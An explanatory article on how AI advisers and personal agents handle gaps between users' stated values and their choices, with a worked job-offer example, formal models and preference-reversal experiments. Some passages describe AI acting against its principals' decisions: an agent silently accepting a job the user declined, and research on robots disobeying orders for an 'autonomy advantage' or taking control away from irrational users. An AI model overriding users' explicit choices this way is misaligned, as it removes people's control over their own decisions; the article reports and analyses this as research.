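# AI advisers that act on stated values and point out conflicts with the user's choices

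## What such an adviser does, with a worked example

An AI adviser is a computer program that helps a person make decisions, such as which job to take, where to put savings or what to cook this week. Most current ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can hold a conversation and follow instructions in ordinary language. To be useful, the adviser needs some information about what the person wants. It can learn this from what the person says matters to them, in conversation, in a questionnaire or in a standing instruction, and from their past choices, including which earlier suggestions they ignored.

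People's stated values and their choices often conflict. People say they want to save money and then spend it, or say their health comes first and then order fries. Psychologists call this the attitude–behaviour gap, and *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, cites work on it going back to 1934. An adviser that has information about both must act on the stated values, the choices or some mix of the two, and must either mention the mismatch or keep quiet about it.

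### Two jobs

A woman has two job offers. Some weeks earlier, she told an AI assistant that in her next job she cared most about time with her family, then pay, then interesting work. When the assistant asked for numbers, she weighted family time at 0.5, pay at 0.3 and interesting work at 0.2. The assistant now scores each offer from 0 to 10 on all three, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

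| | Weight | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family time | 0.5 | 8 | 4 |
| Pay | 0.3 | 5 | 9 |
| Interest of the work | 0.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Weighted total | | 6.7 | 6.1 |

For job A the sum is (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 6) = 6.7. For job B it is (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.2 × 7) = 6.1. Job A scores 0.6 higher, but she picks job B.

Her weights are *stated values*, meaning what a person says matters to them, whether as a ranking, a set of weights, a questionnaire score or a written instruction. Philosophers of AI distinguish further between instructions, intentions, preferences and values. Her *revealed preference* is the ranking an observer infers from her choices, here B above A. She has a *value–choice gap*, which occurs when a person's stated values favour one option but the person chooses another.

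Nobody has yet observed her *reflective preference*, which is what she would want after getting the relevant information and thinking it over. Li similarly distinguishes revealed preferences from "ideal" ones, the desires people would have if they were rational and informed in an ideal world. Reflective preference is less demanding because it requires only the relevant facts and some thought, so an experimenter can get close to it by giving people both and asking them again. If the adviser's job is to serve her reflective preference, her weights and her choice are both evidence about it, and either could be misleading.

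Her stated weight on family time is only slightly above the level below which Job B would win. If the weight on interest stays at 0.2, family time and pay share the remaining 0.8. With *w* as the weight on family time, Job A's total is 8*w* + 5(0.8 − *w*) + 1.2 = 5.2 + 3*w*, and Job B's is 4*w* + 9(0.8 − *w*) + 1.4 = 8.6 − 5*w*. The totals are equal at *w* = 0.425, and B wins only if *w* is lower. Her stated weight of 0.5 is 0.075 above that break-even point.

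The woman's choice of B conflicts with her exact weights but not with their order, so it does not show that she was wrong to say family matters most to her. Someone who puts 0.42 on family time and 0.38 on pay still ranks family first, yet B is slightly the better job for her (6.50 against 6.46). The choice also leaves her actual weights uncertain. If all three can vary, B wins whenever family time weighs less than pay plus a quarter of interest, which is true for 60 per cent of all possible weightings.

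### Three readings of the gap

The choice may have been a mistake. B's salary is a single figure that is easy to compare, while the missed dinners add up over years, so she may have given the salary too much attention when she chose. Or she may have overlooked a line in the contract about weekend work. On this reading, her reflective preference is A, and her weights were a better guide to it than her choice. Li cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) in which about half the participants chose in patterns that do not fit standard models of rational preference. Li's explanation is that people choose inconsistently when they are uncertain, which weakens the experiments as support for the mistake reading. A woman torn between two jobs might pick B today and A tomorrow without either choice being a mistake.

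Her statement may have been inaccurate or aspirational. People find it hard to put their preferences into words, and harder to put them into numbers, so "0.5" may have been her way of saying "a lot". In that case B is the right job for her. The right choice is less clear if she was describing the parent she would like to be, knowing that she has usually put her career first. Her weights then don't match how she decides, though they may sincerely express how she wants to decide. Her reflective preference could be for either job, and she may not know which until she has thought about it.

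The third possibility is that the adviser's scores left something out. Perhaps it gave B a 4 for family time because of the advertised hours, but she knows that the office is ten minutes from her children's school. Raising that score from 4 to 5.2 eliminates A's lead. A consideration might also be missing, such as her dislike of a prospective manager at A. If it should have a weight of 0.2, with the other three weights shrinking in proportion, B overtakes A if it scores more than 2.4 points higher than A on that consideration. With a weight of 0.1, B must score more than 5.4 points higher.

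Adding up scores can itself be the mistake. If job A's salary would not cover her mortgage, no amount of family time makes up for it, and a weighted sum cannot represent that. Li lists such constraints, along with trade-offs against another value, among the reasons people act in ways that do not match their values. In this case the adviser has made the error, and the woman has made none in what she said or chose.

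All three readings fit the three weights and one choice, and more than one can be true at once, but the size of the gap is a clue. A person who gives her weights in round tenths is unlikely to be accurate to within 0.075, and a score that is off by a little over one point in ten is an ordinary error, so in this case it would take very little for the second or third reading to be true. If she had put 0.8 on family time and 0.1 on each of the others, A would have won by 7.5 to 4.8. Choosing B would then require a serious mistake, a badly wrong statement or a large omission. The assistant would learn more by asking her what B has that A lacks than by doing more arithmetic. If she mentions the school, the third reading is probably right.

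### Advising and acting

An adviser that only talks leaves the user to act. If it wrongly recommends A and the user chooses B, the only result is an ignored suggestion. A personal agent is an AI assistant that can act for the user, for example by buying, booking or sending messages. Ortutay (2026) gives an example in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*. A chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent could in theory read the incoming message, work out a reply and send it.

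Such agents reached ordinary consumers in 2026. Meta launched Muse in September, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). OpenAI launched its Dots the same month. On December 2, it extended them from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026).

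These products take in both users' statements and their habits, so an agent can have a record of each when the two conflict. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give dots goals and can set preferences through Custom Rules. A dot also learns how its user likes to work. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, Muse can act on details that a person "only mentioned once". A remark in spring about wanting more evenings at home could therefore shape what the agent does in autumn, long after the person has forgotten making it. Meta's release doesn't explain what Muse does when such a goal conflicts with the person's habits.

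### What the adviser can do about a gap

Suppose the woman tells such an agent that she has picked B and asks it to answer both employers. It could follow any of five policies.

| Policy | Job the agent accepts | What she hears about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the stated values silently | A | Nothing |
| Follow the choices | B | Nothing |
| Execute the stated values and disclose the gap | A | Her weights favour A, so it accepted A although she picked B |
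| Ask before acting | Neither, until she answers | Her weights favour A and she picked B; which does she want? |
| Carry out the choice and voice a concern | B | It is accepting B as she asked, though her weights favour A |

*Disclosure* means telling the user that their choice conflicts with their stated values, and how. *Deference* means letting the user decide and carrying out their decision even when the adviser disagrees. *Paternalism* means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good.

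The first policy looks absurd when the user's choice is as explicit as hers, since hardly anyone would want software that turns down the job they asked for, but it is much less strange when the agent does the searching. An agent that searches for vacancies using her weights might never show her a job like B, even if most of the jobs she has applied for were like B, and she would have no occasion to object. The second policy is familiar from shopping and video feeds that rank items by past clicks, which follow users' choices and have no record of what users say they value.

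The options in the table combine two separate questions, what the adviser should act on and what it should say. Silent execution and execution with disclosure produce the same acceptance letter, but she learns the reason only with disclosure. When the adviser follows her choice instead, raising a concern doesn't change the letter either. Evidence on one question therefore doesn't settle the other. For example, a survey finding that people resent an assistant that overrides their choices would count against accepting job A for her, but it wouldn't show whether she wants to hear that her weights favored job A.

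How well each policy works depends on which explanation of the gap is true. If picking B was a mistake, an agent that silently follows her choice lets the mistake stand, while one that voices a concern gives her a chance to catch it. If her weights were inaccurate, an agent that acts on them puts her in the wrong job, and if it does so silently, she can't tell where the error came from. If the scores left something out, telling her about the conflict lets her correct the agent. Telling her is therefore of some use in all three cases, as long as she hears in time. Once the agent has declined B on her behalf, the employer may have hired someone else, in which case the agent can only explain what it did.

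A rough calculation shows when it is worth asking first. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that B was a mistake and a 70 per cent chance that it is right for her, and let *L* be the loss from ending up in the wrong job. The expected loss is then 0.3*L* from following her choice and 0.7*L* from acting on her weights. If her answer reliably gives her reflective preference, the only loss from asking is the bother of answering, so asking is the best policy whenever that bother is smaller than 0.3*L*. It plainly is for a job but may not be for a brand of cereal, and an agent that asks about every item in the basket hands back the work she wanted to be rid of. The calculation is weakest in assuming that her answer is reliable, because a person who picked B in a hurry may confirm it without thinking any harder.

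Today's agents already ask before taking some actions. Meta says Muse checks with its user before sending an email or making a purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that when a dot shops through ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, users review the items and the total, then approve the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Steele adds that OpenAI aims to give agents more control eventually.

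But a user can give this kind of approval without learning about a conflict. She can approve a basket of groceries after seeing every item and the total, and never learn that it breaks the budget she set in January. Approval also comes late in the process. One use OpenAI advertises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. An apartment that doesn't match never reaches an approval screen, so if the preferences on file are wrong, the user sees nothing to correct.

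The wording of a disclosure also matters. If the adviser says "Your choice conflicts with what you told me matters to you", it treats the gap as her error, which is only the first of the three readings. It can report the same numbers and invite her to mention the school by saying "My scores put A slightly ahead, so I may have missed something about B".

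## Formal models of what statements and choices reveal

The adviser in the example has only three weights and one choice, so it cannot tell whether the woman made a mistake. A personal agent would have far more data, perhaps years of purchases, bookings and ignored suggestions. Formal work on this question shows that no record, however long, can establish what she prefers without an assumption about how people make mistakes.

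### From choices to preferences

Revealed-preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1938, infers what people prefer from what they buy. *Testing consumer theory*, an article on charitable giving, gives the standard definition that a shopper directly reveals that she prefers basket *x* to basket *y* if she buys *x* when *y* would have cost no more. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, she must never also directly reveal that she prefers *y* to *x*. Suppose coffee costs $2 and tea $1, and she buys three coffees and two teas for $8 when one coffee and five teas would have cost $7. If the prices then swap and she buys one coffee and five teas for $11 when her earlier basket would have cost $7, she has broken the axiom.

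A person can satisfy the axiom and still choose wrongly every time. Someone who always gives salary too much attention chooses consistently, and an economist who studies her choices will infer a strong taste for salary. That inference also assumes that people choose what they prefer. According to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, welfare economists took this for granted until behavioural economics took off in the 1980s. They also assumed that preferences ranked every pair of outcomes, were consistent and did not depend on irrelevant features of the situation. Experiments have since found systematic violations of the last two assumptions. Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, mention a case in which the inference plainly fails. A program that assumes rational choice may treat smoking as the true preference of a smoker who keeps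 trying and failing to quit.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from errors

Computer scientists met the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program learns people's goals by observing their behavior. These programs usually assume that people act optimally apart from random mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a program could learn if the person's degree of rationality is unknown.

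The model splits behaviour into two parts. The reward function *R* gives every action in every situation a number for how much the person values it. The planner *p* is whatever turns those values into actions, including skill, habit and bias. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. The observer has to recover *p* and *R* from π, which it is assumed to know perfectly, though no real agent will. Many different pairs of *p* and *R* produce the same π, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

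Any reward function *R* is compatible with the policy π, because there is always a planner that ignores *R* and outputs π. The table shows three such "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function, and a fourth pair that reverses a sensible account.

| Planner and reward | What the pair implies about a person | What it implies about the woman who picked B |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that always outputs π; zero reward for everything | The person values nothing and acts from fixed habit | She has no preference, and picking B is just what she does |
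| A planner that takes the highest immediate reward; reward 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do | She wanted B |
| A planner that takes the lowest immediate reward; reward −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person does the worst thing available every time | She wanted anything but B |
| Any sensible pair with both parts negated | The person values the opposite of what they seem to and acts against it | She dislikes family time and pay, and pursues them anyway |

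All four predict the same action in every situation, even ones nobody has observed, so further observation cannot distinguish them. A wrong guess can also lead to a much worse result. Regret is the shortfall from the best attainable result. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an adviser does, some reward function that fits the observed behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret.

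When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Applying *p* to *R* yields π, so a program for any pair that fits the behaviour cannot be much shorter than a program for π. A program for π needs only a few more lines to output a degenerate pair, such as one with the reward "1 for doing what π does". Degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour can be. Negating both *p* and *R* in a sensible pair adds only two minus signs, so simplicity also cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

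The proof holds for programming languages in which these basic operations are short. One could design a language that encodes the right answer as a single "0", but choosing that language would require knowing the answer. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help either.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that a sensible account is more complicated than the degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account must include the size of that effect and the reason it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and people, and sometimes within one person, so a sensible account contains choices that the behaviour does not determine.

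People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which desires are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they did not learn from observation alone. In a poker example, Alice holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on her cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident play, that he has the better hand. Watching her play other hands would help an ordinary observer tell which is true, but only because that observer already assumes a good deal about people.

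The adviser can't avoid the problem by asking the woman for her weights, because statements are also behaviour, and a complete policy includes what she says when asked. Her "0.5" is evidence about her values only if we assume that people's statements at least roughly reflect their values. That assumption is far more plausible than any degenerate pair, but it is imprecise, because people can exaggerate and their answers about their own values shift with even the order of the questions.

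### When more engagement means less benefit

Assuming a particular kind of mistake makes the problem tractable. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, do this for online platforms. They treat a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones. Some philosophers doubt that people have such an inner rational self. The model has four quantities:

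- *v* is the average value to system 2 of each item, such as a video or a post, while system 2 is still interested.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks system 1, so that the user goes straight on to the next one without considering leaving. The researchers call this moreishness.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have been doing instead, per item.

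A session has two phases. System 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. Once it has had enough, system 1 may keep the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W* and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 foresees this, so the user stays away if the expected benefit is negative, and both figures are then zero. In the table, *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8 stay fixed, and only moreishness increases.

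| Moreishness *p* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length sees steady growth until the user suddenly quits. It also can't distinguish this growth from growth that is good for the user. If *p* stays at zero and *q* rises to 0.9, sessions average ten items and the benefit is 20. Sessions are just as long with *q* at 0.8 and *p* at five-sixths, but the benefit is 5.

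Moreish content can still benefit the user, because it may also be better. If *v* rises by *a* per unit of *p*, making content more moreish helps the user until *W*/(1 − *p*)² exceeds *a*/(1 − *q*), when the harm from extra unwanted time outweighs the gain from better content. If *v* starts at 3 and rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 added to *p*, this happens at *p* = 0.55. From there to about 0.94, engagement keeps rising while the benefit falls to zero.

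Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most beneficial, the most engaging content must either be more moreish or hold system 2's interest for longer with less valuable items. A long series of instructional videos is an example of the second case if one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit.

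A platform needs evidence from outside the session to find out which case it is in. The researchers suggest surveying users about their satisfaction. If longer sessions leave people less satisfied, the content is probably too moreish. The platform needs only a small sample of answers to judge how far to trust its much larger record of behaviour. This method assumes that users' stated satisfaction reflects system 2's benefit.

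### Temptation, and what ratings can add

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study what people pick and not how long they stay, which is closer to an adviser's problem. In their model each item has an enrichment *u*, its real value to the user, and a temptation *t*, its immediate pull. (They write temptation as *v*.) The user picks the option with the highest score

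*cu* + (1 − *c*)*t*

where *c*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on enrichment when choosing. Afterwards the user rates the item, and the rating depends on a similar score with a weight *f* in place of *c*. The researchers assume that *f* is greater than *c* for everyone, because rating something usually takes more reflection than choosing it.

Without the assumption that people reflect more when rating, one cannot tell enrichment from temptation using choices and ratings alone. If an item has a choice score of 8 and a rating score of 5, then setting *c* to 0.25 and *f* to 0.75 gives it an enrichment of 3.5 and a temptation of 9.5, so it is junk. Setting *c* to 0.75 and *f* to 0.25 gives it an enrichment of 9.5 and a temptation of 3.5. In general, swapping the labels "enrichment" and "temptation" throughout and replacing each weight by one minus itself leaves every choice and rating unchanged.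 The assumption rules out the swapped version.

Under that assumption, the best policy in the model is to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. This may not be the most enriching item, because a recommendation does no good if the user ignores it for something worse, and does harm if it leads the user to skip something better. One of the researchers, for example, chose *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first rental DVD and returned it unwatched four months later. An adviser that acts only on stated values could therefore make excellent suggestions that users don't follow.

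Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items and various outside activities. Their method gave users more enrichment than four alternatives that ranked items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or predicted choices. When the platform's items were more enriching but less tempting than the outside activities, even ranking by temptation did better than ranking by enrichment, because it kept users away from the less enriching activities. The method also did best in a test based on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. That dataset doesn't record which films users saw recommended and passed over, so the researchers simulated those records. They also assumed that ratings measured only enrichment. The tests show that the method works when users fit the model, but they cannot establish whether real people's ratings and choices do.

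### What it costs a user to steer an algorithm

A user who knows that an algorithm is learning from her impulses can try to teach it better. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. Again, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, but system 1 decides for how long. In one example, a user wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. The singer's songs keep the user listening longer, so an algorithm that maximises listening time tends to play them.

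She can refuse the singer's songs, which shows the algorithm what kind of listener she is but costs her the enjoyment of the songs she refuses. Call the reward from a calm track *b* and from a tempting one *a*, with *b* larger. In the hardest case, so many other listeners want the singer that the algorithm plays those songs by default. A refusal then earns her nothing now and *b* at every later step, while giving in earns *a* at every step. If she values each step at a fraction *g* of the one before, refusing pays only if *gb* is greater than *a*. Shirali restates this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − *g*), which must exceed

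*b*/(*b* − *a*)

If a listener values calm music at 10 and the singer at 5, she needs to look more than two steps ahead. If she values the singer at 8, she needs to look more than five steps ahead, and at 9.5, more than twenty. If she looks less far ahead, she gives in and gets what suits the algorithm.

A button that signals disinterest can reduce this burden, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, because the user can signal what she wants and still enjoy some of the tempting songs. Suppose the singer is worth 8 to the user and holds her attention twice as long as calm music, and pressing the button reduces her reward by 1. The required horizon then falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Telling a personal agent "calm music while I'm working" could have the same effect if the agent acts on it. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves.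 A woman who isn't sure how much she values family time has a harder task than this listener.

### When inferring preferences beats obeying orders

So far the user has made the final choice. An agent that acts for her must also decide whether to follow an explicit order, such as "accept job B". *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers what the person wants and acts on that. In the paper's model, as in the two-jobs table, the value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. Only the human knows the weights. She is "noisily rational", meaning she orders better actions more often than worse ones.

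The researchers define the autonomy advantage as the extra value the robot gets, on average, by acting on its own judgement instead of following orders. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is correct, the robot that best infers the person's preferences never has a negative advantage, and that always obeying is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. This is because a robot with a long record of orders can average out the person's mistakes, whereas an obedient robot repeats each one. The more error-prone the person, the larger the eventual advantage, though the robot learns more slowly because each order is less reliable evidence of what the person wants.

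The result can reverse when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot that lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed too often but still did better than one that always obeyed. In the two-jobs case, the missing feature might be the manager she dislikes at A. An adviser without that feature has to explain her choice by changing her weights or by treating it as a mistake. If A also scored higher than B on family time, pay and interest, no positive weights could explain the choice, and the adviser would override her every time. A person in the adviser's place would suspect that the list of features was incomplete.

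Milli and colleagues propose a way to test that suspicion. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks, for each order, whether weights fitted to that order alone would lead it to the same action. If too many orders fail this check, the robot probably lacks some features, so it keeps obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

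Two features of the model favour the inferring robot. First, the human's mistakes are random, so they average out. If she instead overrated salary every time, the robot would learn the mistake as a preference, and a longer record would only make it more confident. Second, the model assigns no value to her making the decision herself. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot built to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from them. They add that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

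### The two jobs again

In the woman's case, much can depend on a small assumption about mistakes. Suppose her stated weight on family time is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.10, which measures how far the figure is likely to be off by chance. Her past choices, such as which jobs she applied for, imply a weight of 0.35 with a standard error of 0.05. The weight on interesting work stays at 0.2, so job A is better if the true weight on family time is above 0.425.

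The standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its squared standard error, so that the more precise one counts for more. The statement gets 1/0.10² = 100 and the choices get 1/0.05² = 400. The average is

(100 × 0.50 + 400 × 0.35) / 500 = 0.38

which favours job B. This method assumes that both estimates are right on average. Now suppose that temptation, perhaps the pull of a large salary figure in an advertisement, has lowered the choice-based estimate by 0.10. Correcting it to 0.45 gives

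(100 × 0.50 + 400 × 0.45) / 500 = 0.46

which favours A. Any correction above about 0.056 is enough to change the recommendation.

The two estimates are not enough to determine the correction. They differ by 0.15, which is only 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so chance alone could explain it. More data would reduce the chance error without removing the problem. If the estimates were still 0.50 and 0.35 after thousands of questions and choices, now with almost no error, the difference would have to come from exaggeration in what she says, temptation in what she does, or both. The estimates would still not show how much came from each. A is better if temptation accounts for more than half of the difference, which would put the true weight above 0.425, and B is better if exaggeration does.

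Admitting uncertainty about the bias does not help either, because two advisers can use the same data correctly and still recommend different options. An adviser that expects no temptation, give or take 0.05, gets an average of 0.40 from the original estimates and recommends B. One that expects temptation of 0.05, with the same uncertainty, gets 0.43 and recommends A.

### The economists' reply

Some economists accept that choices can mislead but still want to base judgements of welfare on them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do this without guessing at hidden preferences. They describe each choice by the options available and by "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone judging the person's welfare, such as which option is the default or when the person decides. One option is unambiguously better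 than another if, whatever the conditions, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This rule never produces a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also ranks as many options as any rule can without overruling a choice.

Bernheim and Rangel's framework often gives no ranking. Suppose the woman picks A when she decides a month ahead and B on the day she has to sign. Neither job then counts as unambiguously better. The earlier choice might be wiser because she was less swayed by the money, or the later one might be wiser because the salary felt real only then. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a case of this form and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". An analyst may discard some choices as irrelevant to welfare, such as those made under confusion or manipulation, but must justify each deletion. Unless the analyst can justify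 discarding it, a single choice of B is enough to stop A from counting as better, whatever she says about her family.

*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) identifies five factors that make choices more likely to depart from normative preferences, roughly the person's actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between the present and the future. At least three apply to the woman. Job offers are complex, she has never worked for either employer, and the salary starts right away while the missed dinners build up over years. Marketing would also apply if a recruiter had pitched the job to her. Passive choice does not apply, because she picked B deliberately.

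The same researchers list six ways to get closer to normative preferences: estimating a model that includes the bias, making people decide actively instead of accepting a default, looking at what people choose once they have experience, pooling many people's choices, asking people what they prefer, and looking at what they choose when well informed. Several of these would help an adviser. If people who took jobs like B mostly left within two years for jobs like A, the adviser would have a reason beyond the woman's own record to correct for temptation. It would still have to assume that she resembles them and that they left for reasons she would share.

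What people think of their own preferences is further evidence. Ashton and Franklin (2022) call these attitudes meta-preferences. Their paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, gives the example of someone who enjoys a film and wishes they didn't. If the woman says she dislikes how easily a big salary sways her, that supports discounting her choice of B. Meta-preferences tend to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but a recommender could try to change them too. They are also statements, and Lyngs and colleagues point out that how people are asked strongly influences what they say they want.

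Outside evidence can therefore justify a correction, and in the woman's case it only has to show that the correction exceeds 0.056. The five warning signs don't indicate how large the correction should be, and the six methods may give different sizes. Informed choice comes closest to the reflective preference the adviser is trying to serve, but it also depends on who informs her. In an experiment by Slovic and Tversky that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. If the woman chooses job A after a long talk with her husband and job B after an equally long talk with a colleague, both choices are informed. Unless the adviser can justify discarding one of those choices, Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks neither job above the other.

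## Experiments in which stated and chosen rankings come apart

Bernheim and Rangel's rule often gives no ranking when a person's choices change with the conditions. This matters to an adviser because psychologists have repeatedly produced such changes in the laboratory since about 1970, often by changing only the question. A *preference reversal* occurs when changing the form of the question, but not the options, changes which option a person ranks higher.

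### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The classic experiments use gambles. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with nearly the same expected value, which is the average result over many plays. The safer bet in each pair offered a good chance of a modest win, and the riskier one offered a smaller chance of a large win. Three of their pairs were:

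| Safer bet | Expected value | Riskier bet | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to win $4, 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 | 33% to win $16, 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |
| 95% to win $3, 5% to lose $2 | $2.75 | 50% to win $6.50, 50% to lose $1 | $2.75 |
| 80% to win $4, 20% to lose $0.50 | $3.10 | 10% to win $40, 90% to lose $1 | $3.10 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should ask more for it. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, and in 83 per cent of those cases they then asked more for the riskier one. 127 of the students (73 per cent) did this every time they had chosen a safer bet.

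The students do not seem to have been indifferent between the bets, even though the bets were worth about the same. They rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 to 4, and the ratings for safer bets averaged 3.10 when their prices later reversed the choice and 3.06 when they did not. Carelessness also seems unlikely, because it would have produced errors in both directions, and students who chose the riskier bet seldom asked more for the safer one.

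Two further experiments changed the price question and the stakes.

| People | Price they named | Stakes | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Selling | Real | 56% | 11% |

Asking what people would pay for a bet reduced the effect because it stopped them from overpricing the riskier bets. Their selling prices for these bets averaged $3.56 above expected value, while their buying prices averaged slightly below it. In the third experiment, participants played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8, under rules that made an honest price the best strategy. The sample was small, but eleven of the fourteen participants reversed at least once. Some changed their answers when the experimenter pointed out the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic's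 *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern in a later experiment with customers of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

### Why the question changes the answer

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win, because a price is also an amount of money, and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They adjust too little, which inflates the price of any bet with a large prize. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point and can compare them feature by feature.

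The second experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this. The larger the riskier bet's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more often people priced the riskier bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize was unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses were strongly related to choices (0.82) but not to prices. People therefore relied on different facts about the same bets when pricing them and when choosing between them. In *Compatibility Effects*, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky (1990) generalized this into the principle that a feature gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer, and supported it with experiments on risk and delayed payments.

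Tversky, Sattath and Slovic argued more broadly, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), that the weight people give a feature depends on the task. In one problem, a government could adopt a road-safety programme that would cut annual deaths to 570 at a cost of $12 million, or one that would cut them to 500 for $55 million. About two-thirds of people chose the second, which would save 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 a life. Other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Only 4 per cent gave a figure implying that they preferred the more expensive programme at the original costs.

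Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect. When people choose between options, they favour the one that is better on the most important feature, perhaps because that choice is easy to justify, while filling in a number forces them to trade features off against each other. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found a similar split between qualitative and quantitative tasks more generally, with rating scales in between.

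This makes the choice of the woman with two job offers harder to explain. The prominence effect should have made her more likely to choose the job that is better on what matters most to her, which by her own account was job A. Either something stronger led her to choose the other job, or pay matters more to her than the feature she said was most important.

### One at a time or side by side

In the classic preference-reversal experiments, people saw both bets when choosing but usually priced them one at a time, so both the task and the way the bets were shown changed. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, separated these two changes. People who saw bets one at a time favoured the riskier ones whether they were choosing or pricing, and people who saw them together favoured the safer ones. Some of the apparent effect of asking for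 a price may therefore come from seeing each bet alone.

The same thing happens without gambling. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one of them offered about $24 for the smaller dictionary and $20 for the larger. Students who saw both offered more for the larger. Hsee argues that some features, such as the number of entries, are hard to judge without a comparison, while a torn cover is easy to recognize as a defect on its own.

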